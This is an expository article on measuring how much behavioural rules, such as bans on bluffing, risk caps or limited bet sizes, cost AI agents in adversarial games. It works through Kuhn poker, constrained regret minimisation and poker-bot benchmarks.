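# The performance cost of behavioural constraints on AI agents in adversarial games

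## What it means for a rule to cost an agent performance

AI agents play poker, fly simulated fighter aircraft, trade in simulated markets and defend computer networks against intruders. In many of these settings, an agent must obey limits that are not part of the game. Its designers may forbid it to bluff, limit how fast it can act, or require it to keep a mail server running during an attack. Such a limit is called a behavioural constraint, or simply a rule. An unrestricted agent has no such rules and can use every action the game allows. The question is whether an agent that follows rules loses to an unrestricted one.

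The performance cost of a rule depends on the opponent. Suppose an agent is forbidden to play scissors in rock-paper-scissors, where a win scores one point and a loss scores minus one. Against an opponent who always plays rock, the ban makes no difference because the agent would have played paper anyway. Against an opponent who always plays paper, the ban lowers the agent's score by one point per round, because the agent can at best tie when scissors would have won. Against an opponent who knows about the ban and exploits it, the agent loses a third of a point per round on average, while an unrestricted agent would break even.

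### Games, strategies and learning agents

In game theory, a strategy specifies the probability of each available action in every situation a player can face. A payoff is the number a player receives at the end of the game. When chance or randomised play is involved, players compare expected payoffs, which are averages weighted by probability. In a zero-sum game, such as two-player poker, one side's gain is always the other's loss. In a general-sum game, the payoffs need not cancel, so both sides can gain or both can lose. The standard example is the prisoner's dilemma. In the version given in Murphy's overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), the players lose 1 each if both cooperate and 3 each if both defect, yet each does better by defecting whatever the other does.

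A best response is a strategy that earns the most against a given opponent's strategy. An equilibrium is a set of strategies, one per player, in which no player can gain by being the only one to change. In the only equilibrium of rock-paper-scissors, both players choose each move a third of the time. In the prisoner's dilemma, both players defect at equilibrium, though both would prefer that neither did. In two-player zero-sum games, an equilibrium strategy is also a maximin strategy, meaning that its worst-case payoff is as high as possible. This follows from a theorem John von Neumann proved in 1928. The payoff that the strategy guarantees is called the value of the game.

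Exploitability is how much less a strategy earns than equilibrium play when the opponent plays a best response to it. In rock-paper-scissors, always playing rock has an exploitability of 1, while the equilibrium strategy, which plays each move with equal probability, has an exploitability of 0. *Agents That Certify Their Own Exploits* (2026) explains that an equilibrium strategy can still forfeit whatever a best response to a fixed and faulty opponent would have earned above the value of the game. Against someone who always plays paper, for example, the equilibrium strategy earns nothing on average, while always playing scissors earns a point a round.

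Many agents learn their strategies by reinforcement learning, in which an agent tries actions, receives numerical rewards and adjusts its play to raise the expected total. In self-play, the agent practises against copies or earlier versions of itself. Self-play provably reaches equilibrium in zero-sum games where nothing is hidden, according to Murphy, but in poker or in general-sum games it can cycle between strategies and end in play that is easy to exploit. If every copy obeys a behavioural rule, the agent never trains against an opponent that ignores it.

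Researchers can estimate how exploitable a finished agent is by freezing it and training a new opponent against it. *Approximate exploitability* (2020) is based on this idea, since freezing one side turns the game into an ordinary single-agent learning problem. The trained opponent may not find the true best response, so the method tends to understate the agent's exploitability.

### What rules limit

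Rules differ in what they take away from an agent, and so in how they can hurt it.

| What the rule limits | Example | How it can cost performance |
|---|---|---|
| Actions | Never play scissors | Opponents who are open to that move go unpunished |
| Frequency or risk | A patrol must keep its chance of not getting home below a set level | The agent stops short of its best mixture of moves |
| Honesty and promises | Make only true statements; keep agreements | Opponents can read the agent's messages at face value and plan around them |
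| Speed | A cap on actions per minute | The agent cannot carry out plans that need faster play |
| Side effects on third parties | Keep a service online for its users | Effective moves that disrupt bystanders drop out |
| Acting without approval | A person must confirm a strike | The opponent moves during the wait |

The patrol example comes from *Solving Large Extensive-Form Games with Strategy Constraints* (Davis, Waugh and Bowling, 2019). An evader tries to cross a grid while a patroller tries to catch it, and the patroller should be back at base when time runs out. Every move fails with probability 0.1, so a patroller who leaves base cannot be certain of returning. The rule therefore caps the probability of failing to return instead of forbidding it. The original version of the game imposed a large penalty for ending elsewhere. Davis and colleagues prefer a hard limit because catching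 evaders and getting home have no common scale, and designers who combine the two in one score often choose the weights by trial and error.

Under a cap, the best reply to a fixed opponent may have to be a mixture of moves, whereas under a ban it can still be a single move. Suppose the agent may play scissors in at most one round in five. Against an opponent who always plays paper, it should play scissors in one-fifth of rounds and paper in the rest, which earns an average of 0.2 points per round. Without the cap, it could play scissors every round and earn 1.

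A rule such as "avoid collisions" can take several mathematical forms, and how much it reduces an agent's performance depends on which form is used. *Constraint-Aware Decision Support for Tactical Air Mission Planning* (2026) distinguishes limits on expected cost, limits on the probability of a violation, limits that hold in every state, and restrictions on the set of actions. If a drone only has to keep its average number of collisions low, it may still fly close to a wall when the reward is large enough. A rule that it stay two metres from every wall at every moment forbids this. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (2025) describes limits that apply at every moment as significantly harder for a learning agent to handle, since good results elsewhere cannot make up for a breach.

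It also matters whom the rule binds. A speed limit in a racing league applies to every car, but a company's honesty policy applies only to its own agent, so competitors can still lie.

### Three costs

The cost of a rule is an agent's performance without the rule minus its performance with it, against a stated kind of opponent. S is the set of all the agent's strategies, R is the set of those that obey the rule, and T is the set of the opponent's strategies. The agent's expected payoff when it plays σ and the opponent plays τ is u(σ, τ).

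Suppose the opponent plays one strategy τ and never changes it. Then

fixed-opponent cost = max{u(σ, τ) : σ in S} − max{u(σ, τ) : σ in R}

Both terms are best-response payoffs. The cost is zero if the rule is not binding, meaning it forbids nothing the agent would otherwise do. The formula assumes that the agent finds the best response with and without the rule, but a real agent may not. For example, an agent that plays the even mixture against an opponent who always plays paper earns 0. If a rule forbids scissors, the agent can still earn 0 by playing paper, so it loses nothing. The cost measured in an experiment therefore depends on how well the agent played without the rule.

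An adaptive opponent knows or learns the agent's rule and changes its play in response. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* illustrates this with a traveller who must cross a river by one of three bridges. One is safe, one lies under falling rocks that kill 10% of those who cross, and one has cobras that kill 20%. A pursuer waiting with a gun on the far bank takes the traveller's plans into account, unlike the rocks and the cobras.

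If a rule forbids the traveller in this example from using the safe bridge, the chance of survival without a pursuer falls from 100% to 90%. With a pursuer who knows the rule and can cover one bridge, and with both sides playing as well as they can, it falls from about 59.5% to about 42.4%. The loss is larger with the pursuer, about 17 percentage points rather than 10, because the pursuer has one fewer bridge to consider.

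To define this cost in general, let g(σ) = min{u(σ, τ) : τ in T} be the worst that can happen to an agent that plays σ. Then

adaptive-opponent cost = max{g(σ) : σ in S} − max{g(σ) : σ in R}

A rule's worst-case performance cost is the unrestricted maximin value minus the maximin value over strategies that follow the rule. The algorithm of Davis and colleagues approximates the second value for large games. In a zero-sum game, the difference equals the exploitability of the least exploitable strategy that the rule permits. It is never negative, since removing options cannot raise a maximum. If a rule bans scissors in rock-paper-scissors, the agent's safest plan is to play rock a third of the time and paper the rest. That plan loses 1/3 on average against either paper or scissors, and no permitted plan has a better worst case.

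The measured cost of a rule can be higher against a fixed opponent than against an adaptive one. An opponent who has adapted to the ban on scissors plays paper two rounds in three and scissors in the third. If that opponent's strategy is then fixed and the agent is allowed scissors again, the agent goes from losing an average of 1/3 of a point per round to winning 2/3. The fixed-opponent cost is therefore one point, three times the adaptive-opponent cost. An adaptive opponent would return to the even mixture once scissors were allowed, whereas the fixed one keeps playing as if the ban were still in place.

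The adaptive-opponent cost needs more careful interpretation in general-sum games. It compares the payoffs an agent can guarantee with and without the rule, which assumes an opponent trying to harm the agent. Most opponents in these games want to do well for themselves, and they may treat the agent better if they can see the rule and believe the agent will follow it.

Finally, let the rule bind both sides. Write Q for the opponent's rule-abiding strategies and v(A, B) for the agent's equilibrium payoff when it chooses from A and the opponent chooses from B. Then

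mutual cost = v(S, T) − v(R, Q)

This cost can be positive or negative, even in a zero-sum game, because both the agent and its opponent lose options. Hsain and Almuhammadi (2026), in *Shielded Analysis*, prove a related result for games in which a defender must keep a system out of unsafe states. Removing moves from the attacker alone never shrinks the set of positions from which the defender can guarantee safety, but removing moves from the defender can. When a rule binds both sides, its net effect depends on which side had more use for the forbidden move. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, if neither player may use scissors, both play paper, every round is a tie, and the mutual cost is zero.

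In general-sum games a shared rule can leave everyone better off. If a rule forbids both players to defect in the prisoner's dilemma, each loses 1 instead of 3, a mutual cost of −2. Players can sometimes achieve this kind of gain without an outside authority. *Bilateral commitment* (Bade, Haeringer and Renou, 2009) studies games in which two players may each rule out some of their own actions before play begins, and shows that in some of them the players reach outcomes that beat every equilibrium of the original game. In the prisoner's dilemma, however, no unconditional promise by one player brings about mutual cooperation, because the other player still gains by defecting (*Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment*, 2025).

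The sign of the mutual cost can also depend on how the game would have gone without the rule, which nobody observes. In the game of Chicken, two drivers head towards each other. With Murphy's payoffs, both get 0 if both stay on course and 6 if both swerve. If only one swerves, that driver gets 2 and the other gets 7. A rule that makes both swerve therefore gives each of them 6. Without the rule, the game has three equilibria, which give a particular driver 7, 2 or, on average, about 4.67. Compared with these, the rule leaves that driver 1 worse off, 4 better off or about 1.33 better off. If each driver expects to stay on course while the other swerves, both will regard the rule as a loss.

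Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, look for joint commitments that avoid this dispute by improving on the original game's outcome, whatever it would have been. In their version of Chicken, an agreement replaces every payoff v with v/2 + 2.5. A crash then gives each driver -2 instead of -9, and a driver who dares while the other swerves still gets 5, so neither has to concede anything about who would have swerved. The agreement requires much more than a ban, because it relies on payments between the drivers and lotteries over their actions.

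### Units of performance

Each of these costs is measured in the units used to score the game. Poker results are usually given in chips per hand, averaged over many hands because luck dominates any short session. For video games, races and air combat the usual measure is the win rate, and for markets it is money. Cyber-defence studies often report the share of services or machines that the defender keeps working, which is more informative than a verdict of safe or unsafe. For example, Hsain and Almuhammadi compared two network layouts that both allow a guaranteed defence. Under an adaptive attacker, one kept 22.7% of its machines clean on average and the other 80.7%.

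Elo ratings, which come from chess, express skill as a number such that the difference between two ratings predicts the result of a match. For a player rated d points above the opponent,

expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

where a win counts as 1 and a draw as half. A gap of 100 points gives 0.64. In a game without draws, then, an agent that loses 100 points to a rule should win 36% of its games against its unrestricted self. The same 100 points matter less in a lopsided match: against an opponent rated 400 points lower, the expected score falls only from 91% to 85%. Ratings also hold only within the pool of players that produced them. If nobody in the pool has learned to exploit the rule, its cost in Elo will look small.

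## Calculating the cost of a rule in poker and other zero-sum games

In a very small two-player zero-sum game, a page of algebra is enough to calculate the adaptive-opponent cost of a rule. For larger games, algorithms can approximate it. Most of the worked examples come from poker, where good play requires bluffing, which a designer might well want to forbid.

### Why a rule never helps

As before, S is the set of all the agent's strategies, R is the set of those that obey the rule, and g(σ) is the lowest payoff the agent can get by playing strategy σ. v(S) and v(R) are the highest values of g over S and R, respectively.

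Every strategy in R is also in S, so v(R) cannot exceed v(S). Restricting a side's strategies therefore never raises the payoff it can guarantee.

The cost is zero exactly when some optimal strategy satisfies the rule. Suppose σ* is optimal in the unrestricted game and lies in R. Then v(R) is at least g(σ*) = v(S), and v(R) cannot exceed v(S), so the two are equal. Conversely, if v(R) = v(S), the best strategy in R guarantees v(S), so it is optimal in the unrestricted game. Many games have several optimal strategies, and only one of them needs to satisfy the rule.

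The proof compares the best possible play under the rule with the best possible play without it. It does not cover a program that has only a few seconds to choose and may evaluate three options better than nine. It also depends on the game being zero-sum.

As a cap is loosened in equal steps, each step raises the agent's guaranteed payoff by no more than the step before it. To see why, suppose one plan bluffs 10% of the time and another bluffs 30% of the time, and each guarantees some payoff. An agent that tosses a coin before the game to choose between them bluffs 20% of the time and guarantees at least the average of the two payoffs. The shadow price, which is the gain from loosening the rule by one small unit, therefore never rises as the cap is loosened, and it reaches zero when the rule stops binding. When a designer tightens a cap, the first cuts reduce the guaranteed payoff the least.

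### Kuhn poker

In 1950 Harold Kuhn published a three-card version of poker that is small enough to solve by hand. The deck holds a jack, a queen and a king. Each player puts one chip in the pot and receives one card. The first player then bets one chip or checks. After a bet, the second player calls or folds. After a check, the second player either checks, which ends the betting, or bets, in which case the first player calls or folds. If nobody folds, the higher card wins. A player wins or loses two chips when someone calls a bet and one chip otherwise.

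Some decisions are easy. Nobody should call with the jack or fold the king, and the second player should always bet the king after a check. Neither player gains by betting the queen, because the jack folds and the king calls. Five probabilities remain:

- j: the first player bets with the jack, which is a bluff
- k: the first player bets with the king
- q: the first player, having checked the queen, calls a bet
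- s: the second player bets with the jack after a check, which is also a bluff
- t: the second player calls a bet with the queen

The six possible deals are equally likely.

| First player's card | Second player's card | First player's average payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Jack | Queen | −1 + j(2 − 3t) |
| Jack | King | −1 − j |
| Queen | Jack | 1 − s(2 − 3q) |
| Queen | King | −1 − q |
| King | Jack | 1 + s(1 − k) |
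| King | Queen | 1 + kt |

Adding these up and dividing by six gives the first player's expected payoff per hand:

U = [ j(1 − 3t) − q(1 − 3s) − s + k(t − s) ] / 6

If the second player sets s and t to 1/3, every term containing j, q or k disappears and U is −1/18, whatever the first player does. To see that the first player can guarantee the same amount, collect the terms differently:

U = [ j − q + t(k − 3j) + s(3q − 1 − k) ] / 6

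Setting k = 3j and q = j + 1/3 removes s and t, and U is again −1/18. The value of the game to the first player is therefore −1/18. The second player has to bluff with the jack a third of the time, while the first player has an optimal strategy for each j between 0 and 1/3.

A rule that forbids the second player to bluff fixes s at 0. The second player then bets after a check only with a king, so the first player stops calling with the queen and q falls to 0. The first player also has no reason to check a king in the hope of catching a bluff, so k rises to 1. The first player's payoff becomes U = [ j(1 − 3t) + t ] / 6, and the second player can only choose t. If t is below 1/3, the first player bluffs with every jack, and the payoff is (1 − 2t)/6. If t is above 1/3, the first player never bluffs, and the payoff is t/6. The second player does best at t = 1/3, where the first player earns 1/18.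 The rule moves the value from −1/18 to +1/18, so it costs the second player 1/9 of a chip per hand and gives the first player the advantage.

**Capping the second player's bluffs.** Suppose instead that the second player may bluff with probability at most b, where b is no more than 1/3. The same steps with s = b give

value to the first player = 1/18 − b/3

The shadow price is 1/3 of a chip per unit of bluffing probability. A first player who has adapted to the cap folds every queen to a bet, so a bluff against a queen wins one chip where a check would have lost one. This gain of two chips is available in one deal out of six, which gives 1/3 of a chip on average. Above b = 1/3 the shadow price is zero, because the second player gains nothing by bluffing more often.

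**Facing an opponent who does not adapt.** If the first player keeps to any of the old optimal strategies, the payoff does not depend on s, because the first player still calls with the queen often enough to make bluffing and checking equally good. The second player earns 1/18 with or without bluffs, so the ban costs nothing. If the first player instead adapts to the ban (j = 1/3, k = 1, q = 0) and then stops adapting, a second player released from the ban could bluff with every jack and earn 5/18 a hand, compared with −1/18 under the ban. The ban therefore costs nothing if the first player has not adapted, 1/9 of a chip a hand if the first player keeps adapting, and 1/3 of a chip if the first player adapted once and stopped.

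The zero matters for testing because many test opponents are fixed approximations of equilibrium play. *GTO Wizard Benchmark* (Provost, Ilenic and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two kinds of mistake. A player makes a value mistake by choosing an action that loses money against a perfect opponent, and a frequency mistake by choosing the right actions in the wrong proportions. A ban on bluffing with the jack in Kuhn poker forces a frequency mistake, which a fixed equilibrium opponent does not punish. Provost and colleagues tested language models at full-scale poker against such an opponent. In one common situation, OpenAI's GPT-5.3 re-raised only with its very best hands, so an alert opponent could infer its cards from its bets. They note that their benchmark measures only value mistakes.

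**Forbidding the first player to bluff.** This rule sets j to 0. One of the first player's optimal strategies already has j = 0, with k = 0 and q = 1/3, so the cost is zero if the agent's whole strategy is designed around the rule. In that strategy the first player never bets, and makes money with the king by checking and then calling. Adding the rule to a finished strategy can lower the payoff. For example, a designer might take the optimal strategy with j = 1/3, k = 1 and q = 2/3 and delete only the bluffs. The first player then bets only with a king, so the second player folds every queen to a bet, and the first player's guaranteed payoff falls from −1/18 to −1/9.

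The first player in Kuhn poker can give up bluffing without losing value because they can check the king instead of betting it. A ban on bluffing reduces winnings when no such substitute exists. *RL-CFR* (Li, Fang and Huang, 2024) describes a smaller game in which the first player holds a jack or a king with equal chance and the second player always holds a queen. The pot contains two chips and each player has two more. The first player always bets everything with the king, and with the jack can either do the same or check and lose the showdown. At equilibrium, the first player bluffs with half the jacks and wins half a chip per hand on average. If the first player never bluffs, the second player folds to every bet, so the first player wins one chip with the king, loses one with the jack, and the average falls from half a chip to zero.

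### Solving games too large for algebra

Two-player no-limit Texas hold'em, in which players may bet any amount up to all their chips, can have more than 10^160 decision points, according to *Equilibrium Approximation Quality of Current No-Limit Poker Bots* (Lisý and Bowling, 2016). Analysing even much smaller games requires a computer, and the first difficulty there is writing the rule in a form it can handle.

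A strategy is usually described by the probability of each action at each decision. Payoffs are awkward to calculate in this form because they depend on products of those probabilities. For example, the chance that the first player in Kuhn poker checks a queen and then calls is the chance of checking times the chance of calling. The sequence form, which Daphne Koller, Nimrod Megiddo and Bernhard von Stengel used in the 1990s to compute equilibria, records these products directly. Each sequence of the agent's own actions gets the product of their probabilities, leaving out the probabilities of chance events and the opponent's actions. If x lists these products for the agent and y lists them for the opponent, the expected payoff is xᵀAy, where A is a fixed table of payoffs. At each decision, the values for the sequences that continue from it must add up to the value for the agent's sequence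 leading there.

Many rules become simple in this form. The probability that a patrol ends away from base is a weighted sum of entries in x, so a cap on it is a linear inequality. The whole problem is then a linear program, a maximisation of a linear quantity under linear limits:

maximise f·w subject to Ex = e, x ≥ 0, Fᵀw ≤ Aᵀx and Cx ≤ d

E and e define the constraints that make the agent's strategy valid, F and f do the same for the opponent, and C and d encode the rules. The variables w track the lowest payoff the opponent can force from each of its decisions onward. The cost of the rules is the difference between the program's optimal values with and without the constraint Cx ≤ d. The solver also returns each rule's dual variable, or multiplier, which is its shadow price. For the cap on the second player's bluffs in Kuhn poker, the shadow price is 1/3.

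Linear programs become too slow as games grow, so researchers turned to counterfactual regret minimisation, in which two simulated players play the game against each other many times. At every decision, the algorithm keeps a running total of how much better each action would have done than the mixture in use, weighting each comparison by the probability that chance and the opponent would bring the game to that point. This total is the action's regret. In the next round, each player chooses actions in proportion to their positive regrets, so regrets of 3, 1 and −2 give probabilities of 3/4, 1/4 and 0. The players' average strategies over T rounds approach an equilibrium, with an error that shrinks in proportion to 1/√T.

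Farina, Kroer and Sandholm (2017), in *Regret Minimization in Behaviorally-Constrained Zero-Sum Games*, extended the method to rules that limit the mixture of actions at a single decision. The permitted mixtures at a decision form a shape with corners, and every permitted mixture is a blend of those corners. If an agent may bet with a jack at most 20% of the time, the corners are "never bet" and "bet 20% of the time". The algorithm treats each corner as an action and tracks its regret. The error still shrinks as 1/√T, but it is also proportional to the square root of the largest number of corners at any decision, so the method suits rules with few corners.

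They tested it on Leduc hold'em, a research game with two betting rounds and a deck of six cards, or ten in their larger version. A rule forced both players to give every action a minimum probability, which ranged from 0.1% to 10%. The algorithm converged about as fast as it did without the rule, until the players' total regret in the full game stopped falling because they had to make some bad moves. But the players did much better in situations that good opponents rarely allow. In the larger game, the largest regret at any one decision was about a hundred times smaller than under standard methods. An ordinary equilibrium strategy can play badly after an opponent's blunder and still guarantee the value of the game, but when both players have to try every action, each learns how to respond to the other's blunders. Minimums of 0.5% to 1% worked best, and at 5% and above the forced mistakes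 outweighed the benefit. These results are consistent with the proof above, because the rule never raised the guaranteed payoff. It improved play against imperfect opponents, which that payoff does not measure.

### Constrained CFR

A limit such as "return to base with at least 90% probability" depends on the whole route rather than on any single decision. In 2017, limits across several decisions still required the linear program. Constrained CFR, the algorithm of Davis and colleagues, handles them without it. If each rule i has the form fᵢ(x) ≤ 0, a positive fᵢ measures how far the strategy x breaks the rule. The algorithm gives each rule a multiplier λᵢ, which acts as a penalty per unit of violation, and repeats four steps.

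1. The opponent updates its strategy by ordinary regret minimisation against the agent's latest strategy. The rules play no part in this step.
2. The algorithm raises the fine for each rule that the agent is breaking and lowers it for each rule with room to spare: λᵢ becomes λᵢ + α·fᵢ(x), where α is a step size. It keeps each λᵢ between 0 and a ceiling B.
3. Working from the end of the game back to the beginning, the algorithm values each of the agent's actions in the usual way and then subtracts the fines, which are λᵢ times the rate at which that action adds to fᵢ. It updates the regrets with these reduced values and derives a new strategy from them.
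4. It adds both players' new strategies to running averages. The averages are the output.

In Kuhn poker with the second player's bluffs capped at 10%, an agent with no fine would drift towards bluffing a third of the time. The fine would then rise until it offset the 1/3 of a chip that each unit of bluffing earns. If it rose further, the agent would bluff less than the cap allows, and the fine would fall. The fine therefore settles around the shadow price, so the algorithm finds how much the agent would gain from a looser rule while teaching it to obey the current one. Learned agents use the same method, with neural networks in place of tables.

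The ceiling B keeps the arithmetic bounded, but it has to be high enough. With a ceiling of 0.2 in this example, bluffing would always earn more than the fine, and the agent would keep bluffing a third of the time. Davis and colleagues prove that if B exceeds the true multipliers, the average strategy's distance from the best permitted worst case and its violation of the rules both shrink in proportion to 1/√T. Ten times the precision can therefore take a hundred times as many rounds. With a lower ceiling, a violation can remain, but it is guaranteed to be no larger than the game's range of payoffs divided by B. Designers seldom know the true multipliers in advance, but they can run the algorithm for a while, check whether the average fine is at or near the ceiling and, if it is, double the ceiling and start again.

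### The transit game

Davis and colleagues tested the algorithm on the patrol problem described earlier, which caps the risk that the patroller doesn't end at base. The grid is w squares high and 2w squares long, and the game lasts 2w + 4 steps. The evader gains 1 for escaping, loses 1 each time it meets the patroller and loses 0.02 for every step spent on the grid. The patroller's payoff is the negative of the evader's. Neither player sees where the other is.

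On a grid with w = 8, they ran 100,000 rounds for each of several risk caps and plotted the resulting strategies on a curve of risk against exploitability. Every strategy came within 0.001 of both its permitted risk and the exploitability that the linear program achieved. The patroller can lower its risk by turning back earlier, which leaves time to repeat a failed move but also leaves the far side of the grid open to the evader for longer. Because the rule is linear, the coin-toss argument implies that exploitability falls as the permitted risk rises, but more and more slowly, until the cap no longer binds. The slope at any point is the shadow price of risk. A designer who sees the whole curve can choose a point on it without deciding beforehand how many captures a lost patroller is worth.

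Constrained CFR's speed advantage over the linear program grew with the size of the game. At w = 8, the linear program was slower than Constrained CFR run to a precision of 0.001. At w = 10, where a strategy consists of about 25,000 numbers, the linear program was more than ten times slower. These are still small games by the standards of poker. The experiment shows that Constrained CFR finds the right answer where the answer can be checked. The evidence that it works in much larger games comes from the proofs and from the track record of ordinary regret minimisation.

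All of these calculations assume an opponent who already knows the agent's strategy. A real opponent has to discover it, and a second experiment, by Davis and colleagues, gives some idea of how long that takes. A learner played Leduc hold'em against a fixed player whose strategy came from a simplified version of the game. The learner bet and called at random, and saw the player's card only when nobody folded. It then used its observations to narrow down the player's possible strategies, and computed a reply. With cautious statistical settings, the reply did better than equilibrium play after fewer than 100 hands on average, and reliably so after fewer than 200. With more hands it approached the best possible reply. Leduc hold'em is tiny, and a weakness would be harder to find in a larger game, but a player with a fixed habit still cannot count on keeping it secret for long.

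### Restricting bet sizes in full-scale poker

The most extensive measurements of a restriction on actions come from no-limit hold'em, where programmers have long limited their programs to a few bet sizes to make the game small enough to solve. This technique is called action abstraction. According to *The Advantage Regret-Matching Actor-Critic* (2020), every leading poker program up to 2017 used it, and later programs still limited the bets they considered when searching ahead. *Effective, Efficient, and General Information Abstraction for Imperfect-Information Extensive-Form Games* (2026) describes it as widely used in practical systems. A common version allows a program only to fold, call, bet the size of the pot, or bet everything.

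Results are in thousandths of a big blind per hand, written mbb/hand. The big blind is a forced bet at the start of each hand, and in the standard competition format each player has chips worth 200 big blinds. A player who folds every hand loses 750 mbb/hand. A strong professional wins about 50 mbb/hand, which poker players would call 5 big blinds per hundred hands.

Leaving out a bet size costs little if a similar size remains. *Measuring the Size of Large No-Limit Poker Games* (2013) gives the example of a player with $20,000, who has little to gain from distinguishing a $99 bet from a $101 bet. A program limited to fewer, more widely spaced bet sizes may be unable to make the bet that suits the situation, and it may lack a good response when an opponent bets a size that was left out. Strictly speaking, only the first problem is a cost of the rule. The second arises because the designers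 also limited the simulated opponent to those sizes, which left the program unprepared for others.

**The loss from making only a few bets.** Li and colleagues isolated the first loss by playing their program against their own copy of ReBeL, an earlier program. Theirs chooses up to three bet sizes for each situation, anywhere up to five times the pot. ReBeL always considers half the pot, the pot and twice the pot. Both could also fold, call or bet everything, and both estimated the value of a position with networks trained on the fixed menu. Each side knew the other's strategy, so neither had to guess what an unfamiliar bet meant. Over 600,000 hands, the flexible program won by 64 ± 11 mbb/hand, more than a professional's usual margin. Because the players alternate seats, equilibrium play earns at least zero on average, so a loss of 64 mbb/hand means that the fixed-menu program is exploitable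 by at least that much.

Shorter menus of bet sizes lead to larger losses. Li and colleagues cite a result from the developers of DeepStack, one of the first programs to play this game at expert level, that the advantage of those three sizes over a pot-sized bet alone was 96 mbb/hand. Longer menus help, though the choice of sizes also matters. When the opponent could consider six fixed sizes at the decision it was solving, the flexible program's margin shrank to 23 mbb/hand, but it still won with fewer options at each decision and about two-thirds of the computing time. This doesn't contradict the proof at the start of this section, because the three sizes were not a subset of the six and neither program played perfectly.

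Lisý and Bowling measured the second loss, which comes from misreading bets outside the menu, and found that it was far larger. They examined a program that distinguished every possible hand of cards but was built with only the four-entry menu. They built an opponent with access to the program's strategy to test it. After each of the program's actions, the opponent calculated the exact probability of every hand the program might hold, then picked the bet that would earn the most if both players only checked or called from then on. A true best response would win at least as much, so the results are lower bounds on the program's worst-case loss.

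| Opponent's options | How the program reads an unlisted bet | Program's loss (mbb/hand) |
|---|---|---|
| The same four actions, with an exact best response | No unlisted bets occur | 90 |
| 56 bet sizes in the last two betting rounds | As the closest listed bet | At least 2,403 |
| 56 bet sizes in the last two betting rounds | As one of the neighbouring listed bets, at random | At least 1,981 |
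| Minimum bet, 2, 4 or 8 times the pot, or everything | As the closest listed bet | At least 1,849 |

The program was close to unbeatable when its opponents used only the bet sizes on its own menu. Against opponents who used other sizes, it lost about three times as much as it would have lost by folding every hand, and a handful of those sizes caused most of the loss. A developer who tested it only against opponents with the same menu would have seen the figure of 90 and missed these larger losses.

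The results were different when the same opponent played programs from the annual computer poker competition, which also saved memory by treating similar hands as identical. Hyperborean 2014, from the University of Alberta, lost 4,789 mbb/hand when the opponent was limited to the program's own bet sizes and 4,675 when it could choose from 56 sizes, which is no real difference. Lisý and Bowling conclude that the simplified cards caused most of the loss. Losses from separate weaknesses do not simply add up, because an opponent who is already winning heavily from one may gain nothing more from another. The measured loss from a restriction can therefore look negligible in an agent with worse problems.

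Later programs responded to an unlisted bet by adding it to the menu and solving the rest of the hand again. *Depth-Limited Solving for Imperfect-Information Games* (2018) compared this with the older method in a simplified form of hold'em. The test used a bet of three-quarters of the pot, which the older method would treat as either half the pot or the whole pot. The new method calculated only part of the way ahead, and its solution became less exploitable as the program included more ways the opponent might play from there.

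Two recent results against Slumbot, the 2018 competition winner, give a sense of how much a limited menu of bet sizes matters in ordinary matches. Provost and colleagues at the poker-training company GTO Wizard report that their program beat Slumbot by 194 ± 41 mbb/hand over 150,000 hands. Their program handles any bet size and Slumbot does not, but theirs also computes its strategy during play while Slumbot looks up a stored one, so the margin does not measure the effect of the menu alone. *Regularized policy gradient with learned mixtures of Gaussians for games* (Kubíček, Lisý and Sandholm, 2026) gives a closer comparison, since neither program recalculated during play. Its agent has no menu and learns by self-play which sizes to bet, starting from a spread between a third of the pot and three times the pot. After four days of training it finished 13.5 ± 36.7 mbb/hand ahead over 900,000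 hands, which is a draw. Slumbot's five years of development were enough to make up for whatever it lost by using a menu against an opponent that was not looking for gaps in it.

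## Comparing rule-following and unrestricted agents by playing them against each other

Most games are too large to solve, so researchers have to estimate from matches how much a rule hurts an agent's performance. How much they can learn from a match depends on how they built the two agents, which opponents they chose, how many games they ran and whether the rule-following agent followed the rule. For example, Slumbot and the menu-free agent of Kubíček and colleagues played to a draw over 900,000 hands, but this doesn't show how much the menu hurts Slumbot's performance, because the two programs differ in many other ways.

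### Three parts of a measured gap

Suppose an unrestricted agent A scores higher than a rule-following agent B. To see how much of the gap comes from the rule, imagine an agent B′ with the same design, training budget and training opponents as B, but no rule. Write u for an agent's score against a stated kind of opponent. S* is the best score any strategy could get against that opponent, and R* is the best score any rule-abiding strategy could get. Then

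u(A) − u(B) = [S* − R*] + [(R* − u(B)) − (S* − u(B′))] + [u(A) − u(B′)]

The first bracket is the performance lost to the rule even with perfect play. The second is the training shortfall, which is how much further B falls below the best permitted play than B′ falls below the best play overall. The last bracket covers differences unrelated to the rule, such as a larger network or a longer training run.

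Suppose A wins 60% of its games, B wins 48% and B′ wins 55%. If the best possible agents would win 62% without the rule and 57% with it, the 12-point gap between A and B consists of 5 points of unavoidable cost, 2 points of training shortfall and 5 points that the rule did not cause. The training shortfall can be negative, because a rule that removes bad options may make a game easier to learn.

Researchers can measure the scores of A, B and B′ in matches, but not S* or R*. They can therefore remove the unrelated differences by building B′, but they usually can't separate the other two parts. If the gap between B′ and B shrinks as both agents train for longer, at least some of the gap was training shortfall.

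### Designs that isolate the rule

**Switching the rule on and off in one agent.** The easiest design blocks a finished agent's forbidden actions, or adds the rule to its instructions, so that the two versions differ only in the rule. But an agent that has not planned around the rule may cope with it badly. In Kuhn poker, deleting the first player's bluffs from a finished strategy lowered its guaranteed payoff by 1/18 of a chip, although a strategy designed without bluffs would have lost nothing. Switching therefore tends to overstate the unavoidable loss in performance for an agent that played well before.

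In *Characterizing Robustness of Strategies to Novelty in Zero-Sum Open Worlds*, Kejriwal, Thomas and Li (2026) tested ten fixed strategies for two-player hold'em, including one that always tries to raise and one that acts at random. They played every pair for 1,000 hands before and after changing the rules. One change forced players to either bet everything or fold after the first three shared cards appeared. It moved a player's share of the money by about 7 percentage points on average. This figure is hard to interpret as a cost because the restriction applied to both players. One player's gain was the other's loss, so Kejriwal and colleagues averaged the size of the changes and ignored their direction. Luck adds to such an average, especially when the only bet allowed is everything a player has.

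Researchers can retrain one group of agents under the rule and another without it, keeping the rest of the procedure the same. Each agent can then learn to make the best of the options it has, so the measured difference is closer to the unavoidable loss in performance. Both groups need to train against opponents that are free to break the rule, so self-play among rule-following copies is not enough.

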